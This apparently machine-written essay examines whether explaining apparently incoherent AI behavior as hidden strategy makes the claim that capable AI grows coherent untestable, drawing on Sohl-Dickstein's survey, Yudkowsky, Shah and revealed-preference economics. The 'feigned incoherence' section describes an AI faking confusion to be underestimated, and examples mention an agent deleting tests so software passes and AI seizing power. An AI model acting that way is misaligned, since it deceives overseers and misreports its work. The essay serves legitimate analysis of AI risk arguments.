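# Whether the hidden-strategy defense makes claims of AI coherence unfalsifiable

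## The claim that advanced AI will be coherent

An agent is coherent to the degree that its behavior serves one consistent set of goals instead of undermining itself. The coherence claim is that AI systems will become more coherent as they become more capable. Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume this claim. It is controversial, partly because the AI systems in use today often fail in ways that look aimless. Defenders reply with the hidden-strategy defense, which holds that behavior that looks incoherent may serve a goal or plan the observer fails to recognize. Critics object that this reply could be used to protect the claim from any observation. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the defender is claiming, since "coherent" can mean several things.

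### Utility, coherence and goal-directedness

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. If she thinks the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10(1 − p) on average and taking it is worth 8, so she should take it whenever p is above 0.2. A utility maximizer always chooses this way, picking the option with the highest average number given its beliefs. Katja Grace points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the computation is intractable, so every real agent only approximates the ideal.

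Coherence fails most clearly when no set of numbers could fit an agent's preferences. Grace's example is a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The first three preferences require apples to have a higher number than pears, but the last requires them to have a lower one. If the creature starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a pear, pay another to swap the pear for an orange, accept a banana for the orange, and pay a third penny to swap the banana for the original apple. It then has the same apple and three fewer pennies.

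People call this kind of reasoning a coherence argument. An agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to become consistent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended the idea against Rohin Shah, who had denied that such arguments show that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals. A year later she was more cautious about where the pressure toward consistency leads. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and fixes this by valuing the two equally. It still has the original cycle of preferences, so it is no more coherent than before.

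Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behavior is well predicted by supposing that it pursues a stated goal. For example, a man pats his coat pockets, looks under the newspaper and walks back to the car. If you suppose that he wants his keys, you can predict most of this, including that he will stop when he finds them. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to hold your room at 68 degrees.

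An agent can be goal-directed without being coherent. Suppose a man saves diligently all week and gambles the money away on Saturday. His behavior is easy to predict from one goal on Tuesday and from another on Saturday, but over the whole week his gambling undoes his saving.

### Why some risk arguments need coherence

Grace outlines the basic case for catastrophic risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future away from humans.

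The argument relies on coherence to get from its first step to its second. An agent that always maximizes some utility function has a reason to control anything that helps it affect the outcome, which for many utility functions is nearly everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete for energy if each project might fail for lack of it.

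The inference depends on this consistency. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in a wide range of circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace gives the example of a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The machine gets the house tidy, but nothing in it searches for strange new ways to do so or leads it to rebuild itself as a more single-minded tidier. She adds that buyers may well prefer such machines if the alternative is a maximizer that nobody can safely give the right goal.

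Coherent and incoherent systems also fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe misalignment risk as the worry that an AI will pursue an unintended goal with superhuman competence, perhaps seizing power along the way. Erratic failure is more like an industrial accident. Their summary of the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. Random errors can also accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, but they serve no common goal, and a second run often gives the right answer. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes the same kind of error on every run and directs its separate actions toward one outcome. It may also behave well until its goal and its owner's interests diverge.

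### An action, a system and a trend

The coherence claim is that AI systems will pursue their goals more consistently as they become more capable. It is a claim about a trend, which is different from a claim about one action or one system. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair some software, and the agent deletes a test the software has to pass. One observer says the deletion served a goal, since a missing test cannot fail, which is a claim about an action. Another says that in everything it does, the agent aims for high test scores rather than working software, which is a claim about a system. Only a third observer, who says next year's more capable agent will pursue its goals more consistently than this one does, is making the coherence claim.

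People treat these claims as one, but none of them implies another. The deletion may have been purposeful even if the agent's actions have no common aim, just as the gambler's actions on Saturday make sense on their own but not with the rest of his week. A thermostat has one consistent goal, but that isn't evidence about whether more capable devices are more consistent. And coherence might rise with capability across AI systems even if this deletion was accidental.

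These claims also require different evidence. Judging the deletion requires an account of what it achieved, while judging the agent requires a long record of its behavior in varied circumstances. Testing the trend requires many systems of different capability, and separate measures of capability and coherence. The cleverness of a single odd move is very weak evidence that coherence rises with capability, though people often present it as if it were much stronger.

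Researchers still disagree about whether AI becomes more coherent as it advances. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training. It cites Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more internally consistent preferences, and it describes training that makes models behave the same when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. But it also cites Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, who found in 2026 that even capable models were substantially incoherent, although reasoning reduced the incoherence.

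### The 2023 survey

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, started the present dispute in March 2023 with a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed the reverse of the coherence claim, the hot mess hypothesis that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. His first example was humans, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage themselves. He also argued that when language models misbehave, they are hardly ever pursuing a clear rival goal, and that a small change in the phrasing of the prompt can change what they do. More generally, he reasoned that acting only in service of one goal is a severe constraint on any system, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

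The hypothesis and the coherence claim cannot both be true, but both could be false. They would both be false if coherence had no consistent relation to intelligence, or if it fell and then rose as intelligence increased.

Neither intelligence nor coherence had an agreed measure, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. His 14 subjects all had or were working toward a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One of the list-makers also rated intelligence. Hägele and colleagues, in restating the design, count 15 subjects.) Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the subjects his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them. He asked no rater about both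 qualities, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

Raters were told to judge intelligence by an entity's capability, setting aside how effectively the entity uses it. Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways, hoping to reduce ambiguity. He asked how well one can explain the entity's behavior as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", how well the behavior fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

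When he averaged the ranks, entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. This held within each group of living creatures, organizations and machine learning models. But at the same judged intelligence, raters considered the models far less coherent than living creatures.

The survey recorded people's judgments of how coherently entities such as ants and language models behave, without observing the behavior itself. Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, acknowledge this in their summary when they write that smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently. Their own experiments measure model outputs instead.

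Coherence rankings also often differed a great deal from one judge to the next, while intelligence rankings looked similar, even across categories. Sohl-Dickstein reported this himself and called the study a pilot. The downward slope was larger than the standard errors, so it remains despite the disagreement, but the disagreement makes it unclear what the slope measures.

### Simple goals and self-defeating behavior

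Several commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought that the wording had produced much of the result. One observed that Sohl-Dickstein's own diagram shows a thermostat as extremely coherent and low in intelligence, though its responses look like the pursuit of a goal only in the narrow setting it was built for. Another suspected that raters were judging how simply each thing could be described. A thirsty oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever, but it still seems more coherent than a rat because there is less to describe.

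The question mixes "has a simple goal" with "does not undermine itself", and an entity can have one property without the other. If a charity runs forty programs that never interfere with each other, a rater looking for a simple goal will mark it down, but one looking for self-sabotage will not. For a novelist with a single ambition who deletes every evening what she wrote that morning, only the rater looking for self-sabotage will mark her down. A utility function can be as complicated as you like, so the charity could have one that weighs all forty programs. But a rater sorting 60 entities may well take "single fixed utility function" to mean "one simple aim". If smarter entities merely have more aims, and more varied ones, such a rater will report that coherence falls as intelligence rises, without having noticed any self-sabotage.

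The difference between having complicated goals and undermining oneself matters a lot for the risk argument. An agent with complicated goals that rarely undermines itself can still want the same energy as everyone else. Evidence that capable agents undermine themselves would weaken the argument, but the survey cannot distinguish it from evidence that they are hard to summarize. Sohl-Dickstein himself acknowledged that well-motivated actions may look incoherent to people who do not understand them.

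Commenters also criticized the sample. One argued that people asked to list institutions will name notable ones, and that an institution can become notable by being clever or by being well organized. Because institutions that are neither don't make the list, the two traits will seem to trade off among those that do, even if they are unrelated in the world at large. The commenter did not think this applied to the animals and plants. Another noted that only two of the five intelligence raters had placed GPT-3, then a well-known language model, above an oak tree, and that the data on humans alone did not seem to support the hypothesis much.

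The slope in the raters' judgments may nevertheless reflect a real difference between agents. One commenter suggested that more intelligent agents have more options, and that choosing well from a larger set is harder, so what they typically do falls further short of the best they could do. A person who runs the heater on a cold day with the window open looks foolish, but a thermostat that does the same does not, because it has no means of shutting the window.

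In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub Kraus judged the arguments reasonable and made in good faith, but too weak to give the conclusions significant support. That seems right, since the study had six coherence raters and they disagreed with one another. A harsher critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls it unserious of Hägele and colleagues to present the survey in 2026 as a separate line of evidence alongside their experiments.

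Other commenters on Sohl-Dickstein's post doubted that the result would be reassuring even if it were true. One wrote that humans may be less coherent than amoebas, yet they routinely kill amoebas with bleach. Another proposed replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments with the product of intelligence and coherence. A system could then become less coherent and still become more dangerous if its intelligence grew fast enough. Both points are reasons not to treat incoherence as proof of safety. But neither restores the step from having a consistent goal to seeking control over everything, and an argument that relies on that step still needs the claim that advanced AI will be coherent.

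One commenter expected coherence to appear only at intelligence well above the average human's, so a survey of ants, institutions and present-day models could provide little evidence either way. The commenter disliked holding a belief that almost no experiment available today could test. Sohl-Dickstein had also acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent systems might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He said it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

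## The reply that apparent incoherence is strategy the observer cannot read

That warning sign would help only if people could recognize a coherent system when they saw one. According to the hidden-strategy defense, they sometimes can't. The agent's plan may rest on facts the observer doesn't know (an opaque strategy). The agent may have so many goals, and so many ways of reaching them, that the observer can't tell what it is doing at a given moment. Or it may be acting erratically on purpose so that the observer underestimates it (feigned incoherence). These explanations assume different things about the agent, and they differ on what the observer should expect to see if he learns more or keeps watching.

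### Opaque strategy

Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility as an objection to his own survey. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, he wrote, but because crows are smarter, people understand less of what they do. A sea anemone does so little that a patient observer can explain nearly all of it. A crow that drops a walnut on a busy road, however, looks clumsy until a car cracks the shell and the crow returns to eat.

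The best case for strategy the observer cannot read is a comparison in *Strong uncontainability*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. Someone from the tenth century, asked how people in the twentieth might cool a house, could offer sensible ideas, such as building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. However clever he was, he wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if he somehow drew the exact blueprint of one, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

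This form of the defense assumes that the agent knows something relevant that the observer doesn't, and that it is using the knowledge well. If so, the agent's behavior should look less incoherent as the observer learns more. The blueprint would start to make sense to the man if someone taught him about pressure and electricity. Seeing the machine run would also convince him that its builder wasn't wasting copper, even if he still didn't understand how it worked. Waiting helps only if the observer learns how the plan works or sees its results, so a plan that takes forty years to produce results could look like nonsense for the first thirty-nine years.

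The entry also leaves open the harder possibility that a superintelligent machine might have strategies nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Even then, we should find the machine's behavior somewhat less puzzling once we see the result, just as the chimpanzee can feel that the room is cool.

A hidden strategy is more plausible in some domains than in others. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. If an AI agent sends a series of odd emails to a purchasing manager, we should take seriously the idea that it knows something about purchasing managers that we don't. But we know the rules of chemistry well enough to doubt that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, so we shouldn't take the hidden-strategy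 explanation seriously if an agent keeps trying to make gold by pouring acid on lead.

Surprise by itself is poor evidence of a plan. If you could predict every move of a much better chess player, you could play as well as he does, so a more skilled agent will often be unpredictable. But an unpredictable agent isn't necessarily skilled, since a toddler's route across a room is also hard to predict. *Cognitive uncontainability*, from Arbital, a site that hosted explanatory articles on AI alignment, points out that an AI may be unpredictable because it searches options people have trouble exploring, even if it is less competent than a person. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way.

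### Many goals and many means

A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post explained the survey result differently. More intelligent agents are often more general, with more goals and a wider range of environments. It is harder for an observer to predict an agent by matching means to ends when the agent has hundreds of means instead of a few familiar ones. The agent then seems less coherent, though it may be more goal-directed than a machine that responds to each stimulus in a fixed way. The commenter thought this mattered most when comparing very different agents, such as species or perhaps AI models, and was less sure that it applied to comparisons between people or between organizations.

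Suppose a woman works as a nurse, manages two rental flats and sings in a choir. On Monday her neighbor sees her leave at five in the morning, on Tuesday he sees her carry a toilet seat to her car, and on Wednesday he sees her sit in the car for ten minutes, humming. She may be thoroughly goal-directed, but he doesn't know which of her goals each action serves. If he did, he could understand her behavior without any special knowledge and would find her about as predictable as anyone else.

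Another commenter suggested that people judge a creature by what it does in the places they expect to find it, so one that lives in more environments will seem less consistent. A third replied that ants live in far more varied environments than sloths, and that amoebas live everywhere humans do. This commenter attributed the difference to behavior, arguing that complicated behavior takes a lot of effort and that humans make that effort because the behavior gives them power over their surroundings. If that is right, varied behavior can be a sign of competence.

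This form of the defense assumes only that the agent pursues several goals competently and that the observer doesn't know all of them. The behavior should become easier to predict as the observer learns more of the goals. Watching for longer should also help, since the neighbor will see more early shifts and choir practices, although a very general agent might take up new projects faster than he can learn about the old ones. He should find several smaller results, such as patients getting their medicine and flats having working toilets, rather than a single final one.

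These results also shouldn't cancel each other out. Generality explains why an agent does many different things, but not why one undoes another. A gambler who loses on Saturday what he saved all week has two goals, and listing both would not make him coherent.

### Feigned incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein saw an advantage in incoherence because it is less likely to surprise us. A coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on us, but if models are merely incoherent, he wrote, "this will be obvious at every stage of development". Jakub Kraus doubted this in his notes on the post. He asked whether it had been obvious at every stage that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, was incoherent. He added that an extremely clever and supercoherent system (far more coherent than any person or institution) could pretend to be less coherent.

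Kraus gave the idea a single sentence, but it has some force against Sohl-Dickstein in particular, who had already granted that a coherent system might hide its aims by seeming cooperative. A system that could fake cooperation could presumably fake confusion as well, much as a soldier who hates kitchen duty can drop plates on purpose until the sergeant stops assigning him to it.

A soldier who pretends to be clumsy has to want the same thing from week to week, know that the sergeant is watching, know what clumsiness looks like, and expect to gain from seeming clumsy. An AI feigning incoherence would need all of this and might have to keep up the act through thousands of tests. One commenter on the original post noted that less coherent AI systems would struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly in training. A system that feigned incoherence too well might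 also lead its developers to retrain or replace it, so the pretense makes sense only if the system gains more from being underestimated than it loses by looking incompetent.

The observer is also in a worse position when the incoherence is feigned. Learning more about dishwashing wouldn't show the sergeant the point of the broken plates, because as dishwashing they have none. He would have to learn something about the soldier, and watching for longer only shows him more broken plates. Opaque strategy and generality both imply that the puzzle shrinks as the observer understands more, whereas feigned incoherence implies that it lasts until the pretense is no longer useful, and then perhaps ends abruptly. If the army starts giving kitchen staff their weekends off, for example, the soldier may suddenly stop breaking plates. An observer who sees the final result may realize that the agent fooled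 him, but by then it may have done what it was waiting to do.

### Yudkowsky's argument that advanced agents will look coherent

If the hidden-strategy defense is right, very capable systems may well look incoherent. But one of the best-known arguments for the coherence claim implies that they would look coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on Arbital.

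He starts from the kind of loop in which Grace's creature lost three pennies. In his version, a woman spends $150 on taxis between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and ends up where she began. His other example is a simplified form of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

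u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and the second requires

0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million).

Multiplying the second line by ten gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first. No utility function over these prizes fits someone with both preferences.

Such a person will also pay to end up where she started. Suppose two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch sets which of two gambles she plays. With the switch at A, she wins $1 million on any number from 90 up. At B, she wins $5 million on any number from 91 up. She pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. The first die then lands on 9. Now A guarantees her $1 million and B gives her a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

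Yudkowsky then argues that strong optimization will remove losses like these. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, its programmers may not want to fund circular taxi rides, or training may reward behavior that avoids the waste. He thinks perfect coherence would take too much computation, but he expects that people won't be able to predict any large violation of it, because a mistake simple enough for a person to foresee is also easy for the agent to find and fix. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* describes a similar argument about exploitable agents, which would accept a series of trades that guarantees them a loss. According to this argument, sophisticated systems probably won't be exploitable, because that would interfere with acting competently.

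In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents that don't act as if they maximize expected utility risk choosing strategies that are worse by their own standards than others available to them. If he is right, an agent could avoid obvious waste without being a utility maximizer. That would weaken the argument for full coherence, but we could still expect advanced agents to avoid paying for taxi rides that take them in a circle.

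Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. An agent might keep inconsistencies that do it no harm. Predictable incoherence could also survive if people built a powerful system by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and prevented it from improving itself.

### Unpredictable moves and exploitable mistakes

A defender who expects smart systems to look coherent, but explains apparent incoherence as hidden strategy, has to say when each applies. The obvious way is to separate moves that nobody can predict from mistakes that somebody could exploit. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The model is the stock market, where share prices sometimes fall sharply but people can't reliably say a month ahead when a large company's shares will do so. Similarly, an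 efficient agent could surprise you every day without letting you make money by betting on its mistakes.

When Yudkowsky says that advanced agents will appear coherent, he means that we won't be able to foresee their blunders. That is compatible with behavior nobody can follow. A man building an air conditioner would baffle a tenth-century visitor, for example, but he doesn't pay for three taxi rides that take him back to where he started. This reading removes most of the conflict between apparent coherence and the claims about opaque strategy and generality.

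Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible adopts one plan, and you can think of another that seems likely to yield more. If the machine is efficient, either your plan has a flaw you missed or the machine's plan will yield more paperclips than you expect. Anyone who defends the machine's plan as clever should therefore expect one of these to be true.

Mistakes are hard to identify because what counts as one depends on what the agent wants. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a trader, Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. If she wants more fruit, she has lost out, however many apples an orange is worth to her. But if she made the trades to please the grocer,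 she may have lost nothing.

Richard Ngo took this worry further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The taxi passenger never returns to quite the same state, because she is slightly older, has new memories, and may have a sunburn. People ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to. To call the passenger's loop a mistake, we have to sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important. The defender therefore has to say what the agent is after before anyone can tell whether it has wasted its money. Ngo later wrote that he had lost confidence in the formal definitions he used, though he stood by the broad argument.

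Yudkowsky's 2017 article also describes the reverse of the hidden-strategy defense, in which the observer fails to see an AI's incoherence. If a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, he wrote, "we won't see that either with our tiny human brains". He inferred that it may make sense for us to think about such an AI as if it had coherent preferences. But the same ignorance is a problem for the hidden-strategy defense, because an observer who can't follow an agent may be missing either a plan or blunders, and his confusion gives him no reason to favor the plan.

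Feigned incoherence still conflicts with Yudkowsky's prediction. A convincing pretender has to make mistakes that people recognize, which are the mistakes Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to have eliminated. The sergeant, for example, could predict the broken plates well enough to bet on them. Yudkowsky's prediction applies only when other things are equal, so a defender could answer that each apparent loss brings a larger gain. But then the prediction doesn't cover agents that gain by looking foolish, and the defender needs a way to identify them that doesn't rely on the foolish behavior itself. Evidence that a system knew it was being tested, and that a bad score would benefit it, would be a start.

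Yudkowsky describes agents as becoming more coherent as people optimize them more. On his account, a system partway through that process should still make real mistakes, which is a simpler explanation than hidden strategy when a system in use today behaves erratically. The Arbital article on efficiency, written before today's language models, warns that even chess programs far better than any human had not reached the point where every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Corporations can make mistakes for years that are obvious to outsiders, and their share prices often jump when they fire the chief executive. If an AI agent books the same flight twice and then cancels both, the explanation that best fits Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody has optimized the agent enough yet. The agent could still be hiding a plan, but his argument gives no reason to think so.

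## The argument that this reply leaves the claim untestable

An agent that books a flight twice and cancels both bookings has probably blundered, but anyone determined to believe in a plan can answer that we haven't found it yet. He can give the same answer about the next odd thing the agent does, and about the one after that. Critics of the hidden-strategy defense object that it works equally well for every action, so a claim defended this way no longer tells us anything. Their argument has five steps:

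1. Whatever an agent does, its behavior maximizes some utility function.
2. The hidden-strategy defense lets the defender choose that function after seeing the behavior, and doesn't require him to say which one he chose.
3. So no behavior counts against the claim that the agent is coherent.
4. A claim that nothing could count against forecasts nothing.
5. So the coherence claim, defended this way, can't support a prediction that advanced AI will be dangerous.

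The argument concerns how useful the coherence claim is as a forecast once someone defends it this way. It doesn't show that advanced AI will be incoherent, since people can defend a true claim badly.

### Some utility function fits any behavior

A utility function that fits the agent's behavior is easy to construct. It assigns 1 to the full history of what the agent did and 0 to every other possible history. The agent got the highest utility available, so it did what a maximizer of this function would have done. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any record of behavior is consistent with the agent's being coherent, and credits the point to Rohin Shah.

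Shah made this argument in a 2018 post, using a version of the function that also covers what the agent would have done in other circumstances. At each step the agent gets 1 for taking the action it would in fact take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for anything else. This version needs a small correction, because an agent might gain by acting out of character once if that let it survive longer and collect more points. The function therefore has to give 0 at every step after the first deviation.

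One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches because its motors run off a random number generator. We can construct a utility function that ranks whatever the robot does as best, even breaking down, but nobody would say the robot has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates his reasoning in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

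Functions that fit the same past can also predict different behavior in the future. Suppose a delivery robot turns left out of the depot on Monday, right on Tuesday and left on Wednesday. One function gives 1 to every history that begins this way and continues with a right turn on Thursday, and 0 to all others. Another does the same for a left turn on Thursday. Both fit everything the robot has done, but they predict opposite turns on Thursday. Over the next thirty days the robot could make more than a billion sequences of turns, and for each one some function fits the past and predicts that sequence. If all you know is that the robot maximizes some utility function, you can't rule out any of these sequences.

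Utility functions are normally useful because they are shorter than the behavior they describe. With twenty possible outcomes, a complete record of which one an agent would pick from each pair has 190 entries. If the agent's choices are consistent, a ranking of the twenty outcomes can replace the record, and you can use it to predict choices you haven't seen. The function that fits anything saves no work, because you need the agent's whole history before you can write it down.

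Sohl-Dickstein considered maximizing a utility function a severe constraint, whereas Shah considered it no constraint at all. They can both be right, because Sohl-Dickstein had a single well-defined goal in mind and Shah allowed the function to assign any numbers to entire histories.

The claim that AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable requires something close to Sohl-Dickstein's sense of coherence. In Shah's sense, everything is already perfectly coherent, including the twitching robot and a rock, so nothing can become more coherent. Pointing out that some utility function always fits may therefore save a defender's claim about one agent, but it rules out the trend.

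The best objection to this part of the critics' argument is that nobody who makes the coherence claim has such functions in mind. An agent could value going in circles for its own sake, but the kind of training that Yudkowsky expects to eliminate circular taxi rides should also eliminate a taste for them. That is a good answer to anyone who believes Shah's construction refutes the case for coherent AI. But if an agent keeps going in circles after a lot of such training, a defender who has given this answer can no longer explain the behavior by saying that perhaps the agent likes circles.

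### Limiting the goals in advance

Economists have studied what difference such a commitment makes. Their theory of revealed preference tries to infer people's preferences from their purchases. Suppose that one week tea costs $1 a pound and coffee costs $2, and a man buys one pound of tea and two of coffee for $5, although two pounds of tea and one of coffee would have cost $4. The next week the prices swap, and he buys two pounds of tea and one of coffee for $5, although his old basket would have cost $4.

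Assume only that he has a utility function u over baskets, and that more of either good is always better. Write each basket as a pair, with tea first. In the first week he could have spent the same $5 on (3, 1) but took (1, 2), so

u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1).

In the second week he could have spent the same $5 on (1, 3) but took (2, 1), so

u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2).

Each basket would have to be better than the other, so no such function exists. This conclusion requires the assumption that more is better, because without it a function that gives every basket the same number would fit both weeks.

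The contradiction disappears if his utility can depend on prices as well as baskets. Let t and c be the pounds of tea and coffee he buys, let p and q be their prices, and suppose that he maximizes

t^(p²) × c^(q²).

In the first week this is t × c⁴, which is 16 for the basket he bought and lower for anything else he could have bought with $5. In the second week it is t⁴ × c, which is again highest for the basket he bought that week. More tea or coffee is still better at any given prices. He may be a host who likes to serve guests whatever is expensive.

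This formula also applies to weeks that haven't happened yet. If tea costs $1 a pound and coffee costs $3, a man with $5 should spend nine-tenths of it on coffee, buying a pound and a half of coffee and half a pound of tea. If he buys five pounds of tea instead, the formula is wrong. A function that gives 1 to his first two purchases and 0 to everything else fits the first two weeks just as well, but it implies nothing about the third.

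The first test refuted a whole class of utility functions without anyone naming one, which bears on the critics' complaint that the defender leaves the goal unnamed. The economist Bruce Caldwell made a similar complaint in 1983, when he compared the claim that people maximize something unspecified to the claim that they maximize "glitch", when nobody knows what glitch is. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) disagreed in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*. They count a person as a maximizer if a single ranking of the options accounts for all his choices, whatever the ranking is based on. Once we settle what the options are, an inconsistent pair of choices refutes the claim that he maximizes glitch, even if nobody knows what glitch is.

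A defender can make a testable claim without naming the agent's goal, as long as he limits what the goal could be. The critics' complaint therefore applies only to a defender who accepts no such limit.

Naming the goal in advance allows sharper tests of the claim. Suppose an observer thinks a software agent deletes tests because its goal is a high test score. He should expect it to delete tests it can't pass, leave alone the ones it can, and stop deleting tests if a missing test counts as a failure. If it keeps deleting them after that change, he was wrong about its goal. He can propose another goal, but that is a new hypothesis, and the old one's successful predictions don't count as evidence for it.

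If we know an agent's goal, we can even correctly predict behavior that looks inconsistent. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which a woman chooses a row and a man chooses a column at the same time. Each cell lists her payoff first, then his.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Center** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

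Center never gives the woman less than Bottom and sometimes gives her more, so the man expects her not to play Bottom. His best choice is then Right, and hers is Top, which gives her 2. Without Center, the man can gain only from Middle, which might give him 10, so he chooses it. Top would then give her nothing, so she plays Bottom and gets 1.

Someone who watches only the woman sees her choose Top when all three moves are available, then switch to Bottom when she loses a move she wasn't using. The switch looks irrational, but anyone who had seen the payoffs could have predicted it. The hidden-strategy defense works in cases like this. An AI agent that negotiates with other agents might well look inconsistent for the same reason, and an observer could check whether this was the reason by working out what the agent stood to gain.

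### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists have argued for decades about whether people maximize anything. Herbert Simon held that people settle for options that are good enough. Lawrence Boland answered such critics in the 1981 article *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*. He restated his position in *The Principles of Economics*, where he granted that the hypothesis isn't true by definition and might be false, but maintained that no criticism of it will ever succeed.

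Boland's argument starts from Karl Popper's distinction between two kinds of statement. One black swan refutes "all swans are white," but no number of white swans can prove it. One black swan also proves "there is a black swan," but if the supply of swans is endless, no search can refute it. Boland's version of the economists' premise, that for every decision maker there is something he maximizes, combines the two forms. We can't verify it, because we can't examine every decision maker. Boland reasoned that we can't refute it either, because we can't examine everything a decision maker might be maximizing.

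The hidden-strategy defense has the same structure if a defender says that for every odd thing an agent does, there is a goal that explains it. But this structure alone doesn't make a statement irrefutable. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a claim that, in their first year, everyone raised in an ordinary environment breathed some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by twenty-five. There may be endlessly many people and pollutants to examine, but any thirty-year-old with hair who was raised in an ordinary environment refutes the claim.

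Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, found a counterexample in economics. A shopper with circular preferences, like those of Grace's fruit-swapping creature, refutes the claim that every consumer has a utility function over baskets, and we can see this without checking each possible function.

An example that Mongin takes from Simon shows a confusion that the hidden-strategy defense invites. Suppose someone claims that y is always k times x for some fixed number k. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit if k is 2, but (3, 7) refutes the claim. Now suppose he claims only that y is k times x for some k that may differ from pair to pair. All three pairs fit, because he can use 2 for the first two and 7/3 for the third.

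Claiming that one goal of a limited kind explains everything an agent does is like committing to a single k, while finding a new goal for each erratic action is like picking a new k for each pair. It is easy to start with one goal and end up adding more, because each explanation seems reasonable on its own. A defender might say that the agent bought the wrong part to test the supplier, missed the deadline to seem overworked, and deleted the invoice to hide the purchase. He has then given up the claim that the agent's behavior serves one consistent set of goals, unless he can show how these three fit together.

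Boland answered this sort of criticism by saying that he had been describing how economists use the hypothesis. Whenever a critic shows that a consumer's behavior doesn't fit one utility function, a defender can assert that it fits another. This protects the hypothesis even if it is false, and Boland wanted to know whether anyone could defeat the strategy.

The defender can usually find another function. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a man who sometimes chooses beef stew over rice salad and sometimes the reverse. No ranking of the two dishes explains his choices. But he eats stew on cold days and salad on hot ones, so if we count "stew on a cold day" and "stew on a hot day" as separate options, one ranking fits all his choices.

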